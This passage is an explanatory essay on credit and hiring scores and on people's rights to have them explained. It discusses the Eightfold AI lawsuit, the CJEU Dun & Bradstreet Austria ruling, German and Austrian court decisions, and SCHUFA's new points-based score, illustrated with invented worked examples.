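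The emails raised the share of borrowers who looked at their scores by roughly 8 percentage points. They also made borrowers a little under one percentage point less likely to fall at least 30 days behind on a payment, and borrowers' scores rose by about two-thirds of a point on average.

These averages include the many people who ignored the emails and those who would have looked anyway. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, the gain was about 8 points for each person who looked because of them (two-thirds of a point divided by 8%). That is less than Nora's 11-point gap, but it is a large effect for an email. The 8 points is an upper estimate, because a message from a lender may remind people to pay their bills even if they don't click on it.

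A survey of some of the borrowers suggests why the score mattered. Those who had received the emails were more likely to know their score and less likely to overestimate it. Someone who wrongly believes she has a good score has little reason to change her habits. Seeing the number can correct that belief more easily than a general statement that late payments lower scores.

The experiment is good evidence that regular access to a score helps some people pay on time. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, because most of the borrowers had not just been refused a loan, and the researchers did not test whether a score helps anyone find an error or overturn a decision. The website also listed key factors beside the score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number from that of the reasons. Doing so would require a trial in which some people saw only the factors. Borrowers also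 did not see the default rate for their score, so the benefit of adding it is still unknown.

### The claim against Eightfold

The duty to disclose a score covers only credit scores. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, are trying to apply the rest of the Act to the scores that companies produce for hiring. They sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, in a California state court on 20 January 2026. They want to represent everyone in the United States whose job applications Eightfold's tools evaluated within the time limits for suing. No court has tested their account of the facts.

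Kistler and Bhaumik (2026), in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from outside sources, including social media profiles, location data and records of their internet activity. They say Eightfold combines this with the application and the employer's data to produce a Match Score from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5. They also allege that employers typically read only the highly ranked applications and often discard others before anyone has looked at them.

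Much of the complaint's description of the score comes from Eightfold's publications. The software compares the applicant's skills and job titles with those the job requires, and her profile with the profiles of hiring managers and employees who have done the job well. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairings of a candidate and a job then combines these comparisons into a single prediction. The score measures fit with one job, so the same person could get a 4 for one opening and a 2 for another.

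Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and did not get an interview. Bhaumik, a project manager with more than ten years' experience, received an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after applying. Both allege that Eightfold scored them, but their complaint does not give a score for either woman or identify a particular error in the data about them. Identifying an error would be hard without seeing the data.

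The National Law Review points out that the job applicants suing Eightfold do not have to prove that its software was biased. They argue that the scores are consumer reports and that Eightfold sold them without following the Fair Credit Reporting Act's procedures. Eightfold denies this and says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". It also says it does not scrape social media, according to Particle.news' *Job Applicants Sue Eightfold AI Over Secret Hiring Scores, Citing Credit-Reporting Laws*.

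According to the law firm Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), Eightfold moved the case to the federal court for Northern California, where it was still at an early stage in late April. A defendant can do this without a judge's permission, so the move did not decide anything about the claim. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Act does not cover software that analyses information consumers provide for employers' internal use. The question was still undecided on 1 October 2026, when Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, discussed what would follow if the court accepted the applicants' theory.

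### Whether a software company can be a reporting agency

The Act defines a consumer reporting agency as a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about consumers to furnish reports to others. A consumer report can cover a person's character or personal characteristics as well as her debts, and the definition includes reports that employers use to judge whether to hire her. A prediction of how well someone will suit a job seems to fit that description. It is less clear whether Eightfold makes the report or the employer makes it with Eightfold's software.

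Polenberg (2026), a trial lawyer who represents businesses, takes the second view in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. Polenberg argues that courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered the report, and who controlled the system. A company that sells database software does not become a reporting agency because its customers store personal data in it. Polenberg adds that hiring software produces a score only when someone activates it, for instance by submitting a résumé, and that the developer does not choose whom to assess.

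The comparison with a database is reasonable if the software uses only what the applicant and the employer enter. The point about activation is weaker, because a credit bureau also usually produces a report at a lender's request and doesn't choose who applies for loans.

The source of the data is a better test, and the CFPB used it in 2024 guidance. Under that guidance, as quoted in the complaint, a company that provides hiring scores could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it uses data from sources other than the employer receiving the report, such as its other customers or public data. But the CFPB withdrew the guidance in 2025, as Built In notes, so the applicants have to rely mainly on the words of the Act.

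Outside data can enter a hiring score in two ways. Eightfold might look up facts about Kistler that she did not put in her application, which would be close to what a background-check company does. Or it might use other people's careers to train the model that scores her. The complaint quotes Eightfold's claim to learn from more than 1.5 billion data points, which is better evidence of training than of a file on Kistler. The complaint also says Eightfold's privacy policy describes building candidate profiles with data from LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which would be evidence that it looks people up. Eightfold denies scraping social media, but it could obtain such data in other ways.

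A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If Eightfold loses the motion, the applicants will still have to prove what data it used.

### What the applicants would receive if they won

If Kistler and Bhaumik win, they could receive damages. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each willful violation, and the California reporting law they also invoke allows at least $10,000. They also ask for a declaration that Eightfold's practices are unlawful and an order to stop them. Several federal courts have held that individuals can't obtain such orders under the Act, so the court may have to base any order on the California claims.

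Even if the two women win on every count, the court might not order Eightfold to show them anything, including their own scores. Their federal claim is that Eightfold supplied reports without first getting employers to certify that they would follow the Act's rules on notice, consent and disputes. The claim does not allege that either woman asked Eightfold for her file and was refused.

Future applicants would gain more, because employers would have to follow the rules they had certified. The table compares what applicants could expect with what a refused borrower gets.

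| | Borrower refused because of a credit report | Job applicant, if hiring scores are consumer reports |
|---|---|---|
| Request for consent before the report | No | Yes |
| Copy of the report before a refusal | No | Yes |
| Principal reasons for the decision | Yes | No |
| The score | Yes | Probably, in the copy of the report |
| Range of scores and key factors | Yes | Not required |
| Access to the file and a right to dispute it | Yes | Yes |
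| Track record of people with that score | No | No |
| Cut-off | No | No |

The biggest gain for applicants is getting a copy of the report before they are rejected. An employer that intends to reject someone because of a consumer report must first give her the report and a summary of her rights. If the report includes the Match Score, she would see it while she could still object. The complaint also treats a low ranking as an adverse action in itself. On that reading, applicants whose résumés nobody opens would be entitled to a copy too, and an employer with thousands of applicants would have to send a great many.

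An applicant who asks Eightfold directly might get less. An agency must show people the information in their file and where it came from, but the Act exempts credit scores and other "risk scores or predictors" from this duty. A separate provision lets consumers buy their credit scores, but it covers only scores used for loans. Eightfold could therefore argue that it has to disclose only an applicant's data, not the prediction it made from that data.

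Suppose Nora applies for a job and the report gives her 2.5 out of 5. If her file lists a job as ending in 2021 when she left it in 2024, she can have the date corrected and ask for the correction to go to the employer. That would be better than an unexplained rejection. But if the score is low because her past job titles don't resemble those of the people the employer usually hires, her file may contain no errors to correct. Since no federal rule like Regulation B covers hiring, nobody would have to tell her that her job titles lowered the score.

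Kistler told the New York Times that employers are "not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues", a remark the National Law Review quotes. A copy of the report would give her feedback only if it contained more than the score. She would not learn from a 2.5 what to change. She would not even learn how far she had fallen short, because the employer may read only the top of a ranked list, and the same score could get her an interview in a week with few applicants and a rejection in a week with many.

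A track record would be harder to interpret here than in lending. Eightfold says it ranks candidates by "likelihood of success", but according to the marketing material that the complaint quotes, the outcomes it trains on include which candidates got interviews, offers or jobs. A model can predict these outcomes accurately by learning whom employers tend to choose, including any mistakes they habitually make. And if employers rarely read applications with low scores, few of those applicants will be hired, which will make the scores look accurate. Nora would need to know how people who scored 2.5 performed in the job, but an employer that never hires them has no data on that.

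## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria judgment on explaining a credit score

US lenders must tell refused applicants the reasons and often the score, but they need not explain how an applicant's data produced that score. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such an explanation for some automated decisions. The leading judgment on what that explanation must contain arose from a refused phone contract.

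### A customer too risky for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

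According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the bureau had given CK only a score and a statement that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the bureau had broken the GDPR. The bureau still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already done enough.

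CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna asked an expert what the bureau should disclose. The expert listed the data about her that went into each factor, the formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. With these, CK could have recalculated her score. The expert said the bureau should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all this.

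### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

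Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

Credit bureaus used to say that they did not make decisions. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), a commentary on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, describes how banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank made the decision.

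The CJEU closed this gap in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will pay. This applies only if another company relies heavily on the result in choosing whether to start, continue or end a contract with that person. The person can then ask the bureau for the logic, which is useful because the bank may not know how the bureau calculates its scores. But she may have trouble showing that the bank relied heavily on the score, and this later became the main dispute in the national courts.

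### The procedure and principles actually applied

The CJEU answered the Vienna court on 27 February 2025. It held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The phrase comes partly from the Czech and Polish texts, which use words that mean "procedure" and "principles" where the English text has "logic".

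The words "actually applied" matter most in CK's own case. The bureau had described a calculation with equal weights and a good result, but the phone company had evidently received a bad result. The CJEU held that if the two results differed, the bureau had to explain how it obtained the one that led to the refusal. The explanation had to be faithful to that calculation, so neither a general account of credit scoring nor a true account of some other calculation would be enough.

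The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so the court held that a bureau can't meet its duty by sending a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step. Citing earlier guidelines, it added that a company should find simple ways to tell the person the reasoning or criteria behind the decision, but need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm. A company must explain its decision even if its model is complicated. The CFPB took the same position in the US until it withdrew its circulars.

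The objection to formulas, that most people can't understand them, hardly applies to a short points table. A customer who can add up her own points has both a concise explanation and the whole calculation. The ruling does not prevent a bureau from publishing such a table, but does not require it to.

It is less clear how much detail a person should get about each piece of data. One paragraph of the English version of the judgment requires only that the person can understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". That wording fits better with a right to an explanation of the result, since a list of the data alone would not have told CK why she failed the credit assessment.

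The court did not adopt the expert's list, so CK could receive a clear explanation and still be unable to check it. This is a weakness here because the bureau's first explanation seems to have been wrong. She can separately demand the data about her, including the credit profile that the bureau sent to the phone company, and have any errors corrected. But to find out whether the bureau described its calculation truthfully, she may need a court or a data protection authority, which can order a company to hand over the information needed for an investigation.

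### Trade secrets

Credit bureaus object that a detailed explanation would let competitors copy their models. German law long gave this objection great weight. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice protected the score formula, the weights of its elements and the way comparison groups are constructed as trade secrets (Blasek, 2025).

Since the 2025 judgment, a bureau that invokes secrecy must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

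The authority or court must do this weighing case by case. Austria had a law that generally denied people access to their data if that would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because it fixes the outcome in advance. The weighing also must not leave the person with no information at all. Beyond that, the judgment leaves national judges a great deal of freedom, and two of them could reach different conclusions about the same formula.

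### What would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017, and it does not require disclosing a formula.

Nora's loan application shows how a lender could work one out. Lender A gave her a total of −2.0, or an 11.9% chance of default, and it refuses anyone at 10% or above. A 10% chance corresponds to a total of ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.197, so her total has to fall by just under 0.2.

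Suppose Lender A measures Nora's two features on a sliding scale instead of treating them as yes-or-no questions. Credit history adds 0.2 for every year short of four, and Nora has one year, so it adds 0.6. Card use adds 0.01 for every percentage point above 50% of her limit, and she is at 90%, so it adds 0.4. Her total is the same as before, but she now has many ways to lower it.

| Nora's data | History adds | Card use adds | Total | Chance of default |
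|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are: 1 year, 90% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
| Lower card use: 1 year, 70% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −2.2 | 9.98% |
| Longer history: 2 years, 90% | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.2 | 9.98% |
| Some of both: 1.5 years, 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 | −2.2 | 9.98% |

The lender could write, "We would have approved your application if you had used 70% of your card limit instead of 90%." If the applicant's limit is $3,500, she knows that she has to pay off $700. She can also check the 90% figure, and if she was really using only 60%, she can see that the lender rejected her because of an error.

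She cannot tell from the counterfactual whether 11.9% was a good estimate, because a badly calibrated model produces counterfactuals that look just as precise.

### Choosing which change to name

The lender could just as truthfully have told Nora that she needed a two-year credit history. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that someone always has to choose which changes to name, and that this gives the company power over what the applicant learns.

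A common answer is to name the smallest change, but years and percentage points have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and then adding up the results:

distance = Σ |new value − old value| / typical variation

The method measures typical variation by the median distance from the median. Suppose it is 25 percentage points for card use and four years for credit history. Lowering Nora's card use by 20 points then counts as 20/25, or 0.8, and adding a year of history counts as 1/4, or 0.25. Waiting a year is the smaller change, so the method recommends it. If the lender compares her only with young customers, whose histories typically vary by one year, the extra year counts as 1 and the method recommends paying down her card instead, even though neither Nora nor the model has changed.

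Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also point out that a change in the data may not correspond to anything a person can do. Nora can lengthen her credit history only by waiting, and nobody can become younger. A lender can leave such features out when it searches for a change, but it then has to guess what each applicant can do, since paying off $700 may be easy for one person and impossible for another.

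They also object that a real action often changes several features at once. Suppose Nora follows the advice about card use by getting a second card with a $1,000 limit. She still owes $3,150, but her combined limit is now $4,500, so her use falls to exactly 70%. But if Lender A measures credit history by the average age of her accounts, the new card cuts it from a year to six months. History now adds 0.7 and card use 0.2. Her total is −2.1, her chance of default is 10.9%, and the lender refuses her again.

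These objections show that a single counterfactual is often poor advice, but they matter less when a person wants to contest a decision. Someone who learns that the lender would have approved her at another address can't easily move, but she now knows that her address made the difference and can object to that. A lender could also reduce the problem by naming several changes, including at least one the applicant can make, and by warning her which actions might affect other features.

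### An order to recalculate the score without each item

Two months after the CJEU's judgment, a regional court in Bavaria turned the suggestion into a specific order. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) concerns a woman whose applications to many banks for consumer loans, typically of €2,500 to €3,000, were all refused, mostly without reasons. The credit bureau had told her what data it held, but not how much each item raised or lowered her scores.

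The court ordered the bureau to disclose each score it had sent in connection with a refusal, the probability based on it, and the data it had used. For every item of data, the bureau also had to state what the score would have been without it. If removing several similar items one at a time made no difference, the bureau had to remove them all together and report the result.

That last instruction solves a practical problem. Suppose a bureau deducts points from anyone with two or more late payments, and a customer has three. Deleting any one of them leaves two, so her score stays the same and each late payment seems harmless. Deleting all three shows how many points she lost for them. But the order covers only similar items, so it would not reveal a penalty that either a short credit history or high card use could trigger on its own.

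Leaving an item out is also different from improving it. A model has to replace the missing item with some value, often a typical one, and the choice affects the score. If the bureau deleted Nora's only card account, it would remove her high card use but might also erase her entire credit history. The recalculated score would not show what would happen if she paid down the balance.

The LG Bayreuth thought that its order would help people avoid behaviour that lowers their scores, whereas a formula would be useless to them and valuable to competitors. It also thought that nobody could rebuild the model from the recalculated scores, which is too optimistic for a simple model. At Lender A, as first described, Nora would receive three figures: 11.9%, 8.3% without her high card use and 6.9% without her short history. Anyone who converts these to log-odds and subtracts gets the model's weights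 of 0.4 and 0.6. A competitor that collected letters from enough customers could work out most of the formula. Copying a model made of hundreds of decision trees would be much harder.

More convincingly, the court also thought the bureau owed its market position less to its software than to the many companies that regularly report data to it. Without that data, a competitor who had the formula could not score anyone.

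The woman had also asked what her probability was worth as evidence, but the court rejected this request. It wrote that a probability value is a probability value, and that it was up to the bureau's customers to decide how much weight to give it. This leaves out the track record of the bureau's probabilities, which the bureau is much better placed to check than its customers are.

The court awarded her €3,000 for the powerlessness she felt at not knowing which data counted against her or how she should behave. It accepted that the banks might well have refused her even if the bureau had followed the law.

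### A court that accepted rough grades

In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg took a much narrower view. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) is a notice that the judges unanimously intended to dismiss a man's appeal against a credit bureau. The bureau had sent banks scores that put the probability that he would pay at 1.93% and 3.92%. It had also graded the data behind his scores, rating his past payment problems as an above-average risk, for example, and his use of credit as a well below-average one.

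The judges considered this sufficient. The grades show which factors count, in which direction and very roughly how much, so they amount to a conceptual explanation. The man could use them to notice a payment problem that was not his, but not to work out whether removing it would raise his 1.93% to 5% or to 80%. The notice does not discuss the CJEU's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result.

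The judges also argued that the formula would not help him check his score because he would not know what data the bureau had fed into it. This argument is weak because they found elsewhere in the notice that the bureau had already told him what data it used. Their concern about trade secrets is a better reason to withhold the formula, but it does not explain why he should get grades instead of numbers.

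The judges also rejected the claim because the man had not proved that any company relied heavily on his score. He had two serious payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors. The bureau passed such facts directly to banks, and the judges thought a bank would give them more weight than a statistical estimate. The bureau said it had sent no score in the two cases he relied on most. His claim was therefore weaker than that of someone whom a company turned down because of a score alone.

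### A refusal within a minute

A case from Austria comes much closer to that situation. In October 2023 a man applied for electricity and gas through an agent. Within a minute he received an email welcoming him as a new customer and another refusing him because of his credit rating. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde, later decided his complaint against the energy supplier and the credit bureau KSV1870. The privacy organisation noyb, which represented him, published the decision.

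On the bureau's scale, a lower score is better. The man said his was 403, and a letter from the supplier suggested that the company automatically refused anyone at 400 or above. If both figures are right, he missed the contract by four points. After he objected, the supplier offered him a different tariff, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere. The bureau later checked his score by hand and lowered it.

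The authority found the supplier's automated decision lawful because automation was necessary for entering into contracts. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and checking them by hand at half an hour each would have taken 3,000 hours. The bureau could not use the contract exception because it had no contract with the man, so it had broken Article 22 by calculating and sending the score.

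Both companies had to give him a proper explanation within four weeks. The explanation had to show which data and which statistical principles produced the score, how each item influenced the score, and what effects the score could have on a contract. It also had to be understandable to an average person.

It is sensible to make both companies explain, because each knows something the other may not. The bureau knows how the man's data produced 403, but the supplier sets the cut-off. From the bureau's answer alone, he would learn what lowers his score but not where the cut-off is. The order does not expressly mention the cut-off, but the effects of a score of 403 would be hard to describe properly without it.

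### Who is entitled to ask

On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, held that a person can't demand this explanation before an automated decision has been made about them. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had found that a poor score could lead the company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that ruling aside because the lower court had not established that anyone had made such a decision about him.

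Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled similarly on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the court partly set aside the judgments of an appeal court in Dresden and sent the cases back. SCHUFA had already given the claimants their scores, the probabilities that they would pay, and the types of data it used with the risk attached to each, but they wanted to know more about the calculation. According to Hubrig, the court held that people have a right to know the weighting only after a score has caused them a concrete disadvantage.

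The court also made that disadvantage easier to prove. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company refuses a contract shortly afterwards, judges will presume the score was the reason. The LG Bayreuth had used a similar presumption, while the OLG Nürnberg had expected the claimant to prove what happened inside the bank. The new rule is fairer, because a refused customer cannot see how a bank reached its decision.

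Hubrig objects that the court has reduced a right to control one's own data to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The CJEU's judgment does support the court's position, since it describes the main purpose of this right as letting people contest automated decisions, and there is nothing to contest before a refusal. But people also use explanations to change the outcome, and for that they need them early. A woman who plans to rent a flat next year would like to know now which of her debts to pay off first. If she gets an explanation only after a landlord turns her down, the flat will probably have gone to someone else.

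## The German SCHUFA score that consumers can add up themselves

People in Germany can now learn what lowers their credit score before a landlord turns them down. On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score with a published points table. According to BBVA's customer guide, *The new SCHUFA score*, the old score drew on about 250 pieces of data. The new one uses twelve criteria, each worth a stated number of points. The total lies between 100 and 999, and more points mean less risk. SCHUFA calls it the first completely transparent credit score in the world, and says that consumers and companies now see the same number for the first time.

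### Adding up one person's points

Suppose Nora lives in Germany and has never missed a payment. Fourteen months ago she got her first bank account, which has an overdraft, and her first credit card. She moved house three months ago. In the past year she has asked one other bank about an account, and two online shops have checked her credit. The ranges in the table come from the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), and the points come from the same guide and SCHUFA's descriptions of the criteria.

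| Criterion | Possible points | Nora's situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | None | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 14 months | 12 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | 14 months | 23 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 3 months | 0 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0 to 36 | Has none | 36 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and cards, past 12 months | 0 to 117 | One | 82 |
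| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0 to 99 | Two | 71 |
| Instalment loans taken out, past 12 months | 0 to 66 | None | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | Has no loan | 61 |
| Credit status (record on instalment loans) | 0 to 19 | Has no loan | 9 |
| Property loan | 0 or 55 | None | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 or 38 | Done | 38 |
| Total | 100 to 999 | | 662 |

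The twelve maximums add up to 999, so there is no room for a hidden thirteenth criterion. Someone who has only just paid off a default gets the minimum of 100 points. That rises to 135 after a year and 152 after two, and after three years the default stops counting. While a default is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and just tells the company about the default. According to the same page, an inquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for 12 months, but the page does not give the number of points.

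With this table, Nora can see how many points she lost for each event. If she had lived at her old address for ten years, she had 63 points for it and lost them all by moving. She lost another 63 points for the inquiries, 35 for the bank's and 28 for the shops'.

She can also find errors that a list of reasons would not reveal. If she made only one bank inquiry but SCHUFA gives her 44 points, the number for two inquiries, she can see the mistake. The reason "recent inquiries" would be true whether she had made one or two.

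### What the points no longer say

SCHUFA's older scores gave the probability, as a percentage, that a person would pay. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, Pfitzer (2026) describes a letter that one man received in October 2023, which listed every score SCHUFA had sent to companies about him in the previous twelve months. The letter did not explain why the scores sent to a single bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%.

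The new table would make a swing like that much easier to follow, because he could see which criterion had changed and by how many points. SCHUFA says it dropped percentages because points are clearer, since consumers can add them up.

But the change also removed a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. A prediction of 22% would be wrong if, for instance, half of the people who received it paid their bills. SCHUFA would have to publish what happens to people with a score of 662 before that score could be tested in the same way. Its explanations of the score and its criteria say that payment problems are "statistically" more frequent after many inquiries or a recent move, but give no default rate for any score or band of scores. Nora can therefore check that her points add up to 662, but not whether that score means a default risk of 2% or 8%.

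SCHUFA could fill much of this gap with very little information. If a fixed number of points doubles the odds of paying, as is common, the default rates at two scores would be enough to convert every score into a risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of people at 662 points default and 1% of people at 762. The log-odds of paying are then 3.89 and 4.60, so each point adds about 0.007. Without the bank's inquiry Nora would have 697 points, or a risk of about 1.6%. She would learn that the inquiry lowered her score by 35 points but raised her predicted risk by less than half a percentage point. That might reassure her or give her grounds to ask a landlord why 662 isn't good enough.

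### Which companies use the score

Consumers and companies see the same number, as promised, only if the company has switched to the new score. SCHUFA said around 25% of the companies that had used its older industry scores had switched, as had eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before they switch, so SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028.

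Until then, Nora may bring her 662 points to a bank that uses a percentage from an older model. Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, whom Jäger quotes, criticises the transition because consumers can't tell which score a company will use or how SCHUFA arrived at it.

Companies also consider information that the score leaves out. None of the twelve criteria concerns income or savings, but banks check what an applicant earns and spends, and they often have other criteria of their own. Since 20 November 2026, a lender may by law grant a consumer loan only if the borrower will probably be able to repay it, and must judge this from information about income, spending and other financial circumstances. The published table therefore explains the whole score but often only part of the decision. It also leaves out the cut-off, which each company sets itself, as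 in the US.

### The complaints of spring 2026

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv, looked at what people told its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. Its June report, *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), is based on detailed descriptions of especially striking cases, and states that these cannot show how common such problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. The cases are good evidence of what can go wrong, and of what people still don't understand even with a points table in front of them.

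When SCHUFA changed its system, some people's ratings fell from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", though neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. One man complained that the new system had lowered his rating a day after the old one raised it. Another, who had more than €300,000 available and no debts, felt wronged by a score of 695. The score does not measure wealth, so his money earned him no points, and someone who hasn't needed a loan gets fewer points than someone who has repaid one.

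When people asked SCHUFA why their scores had changed, it gave several of them only general remarks about the procedure and told one that his score was correct and that nothing could be changed. The table shows how the new score is calculated, but explaining a fall would require the same breakdown of the old score.

One complaint shows both how the table helps and what its limits are. A man noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong starting date for his current address. The date can matter a great deal, since SCHUFA gives no points for the first seven months at an address and 63 in the tenth year. He reported that SCHUFA would correct it only if he sent an official certificate of residence, which he would have to pay for, and that it did not say where the wrong date came from. Nobody seems to know how often SCHUFA's files contain mistakes like this. When asked about wrong entries at credit bureaus,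 the German government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026) that it had no findings and referred to the data protection authorities.

Most of the other complaints concern the criteria themselves. People objected to losing points for moving, for changing to a cheaper bank or electricity supplier, and for never having borrowed. One of them asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

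SCHUFA answers that people who have lived somewhere only briefly are more likely to have trouble making payments. This correlation may well be real, but the man who asked about his flat currently has to take it on trust. SCHUFA could support the claim by publishing the default rates of people who have and haven't moved recently but are alike on the other eleven criteria.

A 22-year-old complained that the score treats being young as a risk. SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, but several criteria take many years to satisfy. Someone who opened a first account at 18 gets 23 points for it at 22, while someone who has had an account for 20 years gets 69. If the younger person has also just moved and the older one has lived at the same address for 20 years, the gap grows to 140 points, even if both have always paid on time.

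According to Jäger, SCHUFA replies that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, that other factors count besides address and account age, and that a score can improve quickly. This shows that young people can score well, but not that the 140 points are fair. To show that they are fair, SCHUFA would have to show that young people default about as often as older people with the same score.

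### How a score can fall when nothing else has changed

Some of the downgrades could have come from a change in the weight of inquiries. SCHUFA says it has cut this weight from 40% in the existing bank score to around 20%, which is consistent with the published table, where the two inquiry criteria make up 216 of the 999 points. The other criteria together must therefore count for more.

Ada and Ben are invented customers, each with one rating from 0 to 100 for inquiries and another for everything else. Ada has made no recent inquiries but has a short credit history, while Ben has made many but has a long one.

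| | Inquiries | Everything else | Old weights (40% and 60%) | New weights (20% and 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Ben | 25 | 75 | 55 | 65 |

A company with a cut-off of 62 would have accepted Ada and refused Ben under the old weights, but the new weights reverse both decisions. If people like Ada and people like Ben default equally often, this is a case of model multiplicity, where both sets of weights predict equally well but the choice between them decides who gets the contract.

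In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) measured how often models of nearly equal accuracy can give different predictions for the same person. They used records of criminal defendants in Florida and looked for models that predicted new offences almost as accurately as the best one they could find. A model that was only 1% less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for more than 17% of the defendants. For 44% of all the defendants, at least one model within that 1% margin gave a different prediction from the best model.

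Two models can disagree often and still be almost equally accurate, because when they disagree about whether someone will reoffend, exactly one of them is right. Of 17 disputed cases in every 100, the best model might be right about nine and the rival about eight, which leaves them one percentage point apart. Credit models could disagree much less often, since most applicants are probably not close to a cut-off. Applicants who are close to one have the most reason to care which model a company uses.

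SCHUFA's downgrades do not prove multiplicity. The older scores date from 2016, and SCHUFA says people now take out more small loans and use more comparison sites, so the new model may predict better. SCHUFA may also have moved the line between "excellent" and "good", which would have lowered some people's ratings without changing how they rank against others. The complaints do not show which of these happened to whom.

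SCHUFA could test the new score against the old one during the long transition, because it will have both scores for many of the same people until the end of 2028. It could pick out those whom the old model rated highly and the new one does not, and count how many default. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* recommends this kind of comparison, because where two models disagree about a large enough group, the outcomes will show that at least one of them is wrong and can be improved. If the downgraded people go on paying as reliably as their old scores implied, they have a strong case against the new score. Only SCHUFA and the companies that supply its data could carry out this test, since a downgraded customer can't do it with a points table.

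### Gaming the table, and living by it

A common argument against publishing a scoring formula is that people will do whatever earns points without becoming more likely to pay, so the score will become less and less predictive.

Most of SCHUFA's table is hard to exploit. By far the most points are for having no defaults, and someone who pays every bill to get them is doing what lenders want. Four criteria, worth up to 280 points together, depend on how long an account, a card, a credit line or an address has existed, and people can't speed that up. Some tricks are possible but hardly worth the trouble. Someone who has never had an instalment loan could take out a small one and repay it, which would raise her credit status from 9 points to 19. But she would have 0 points for this criterion while repaying, and would also lose points for a year for having taken out a loan.

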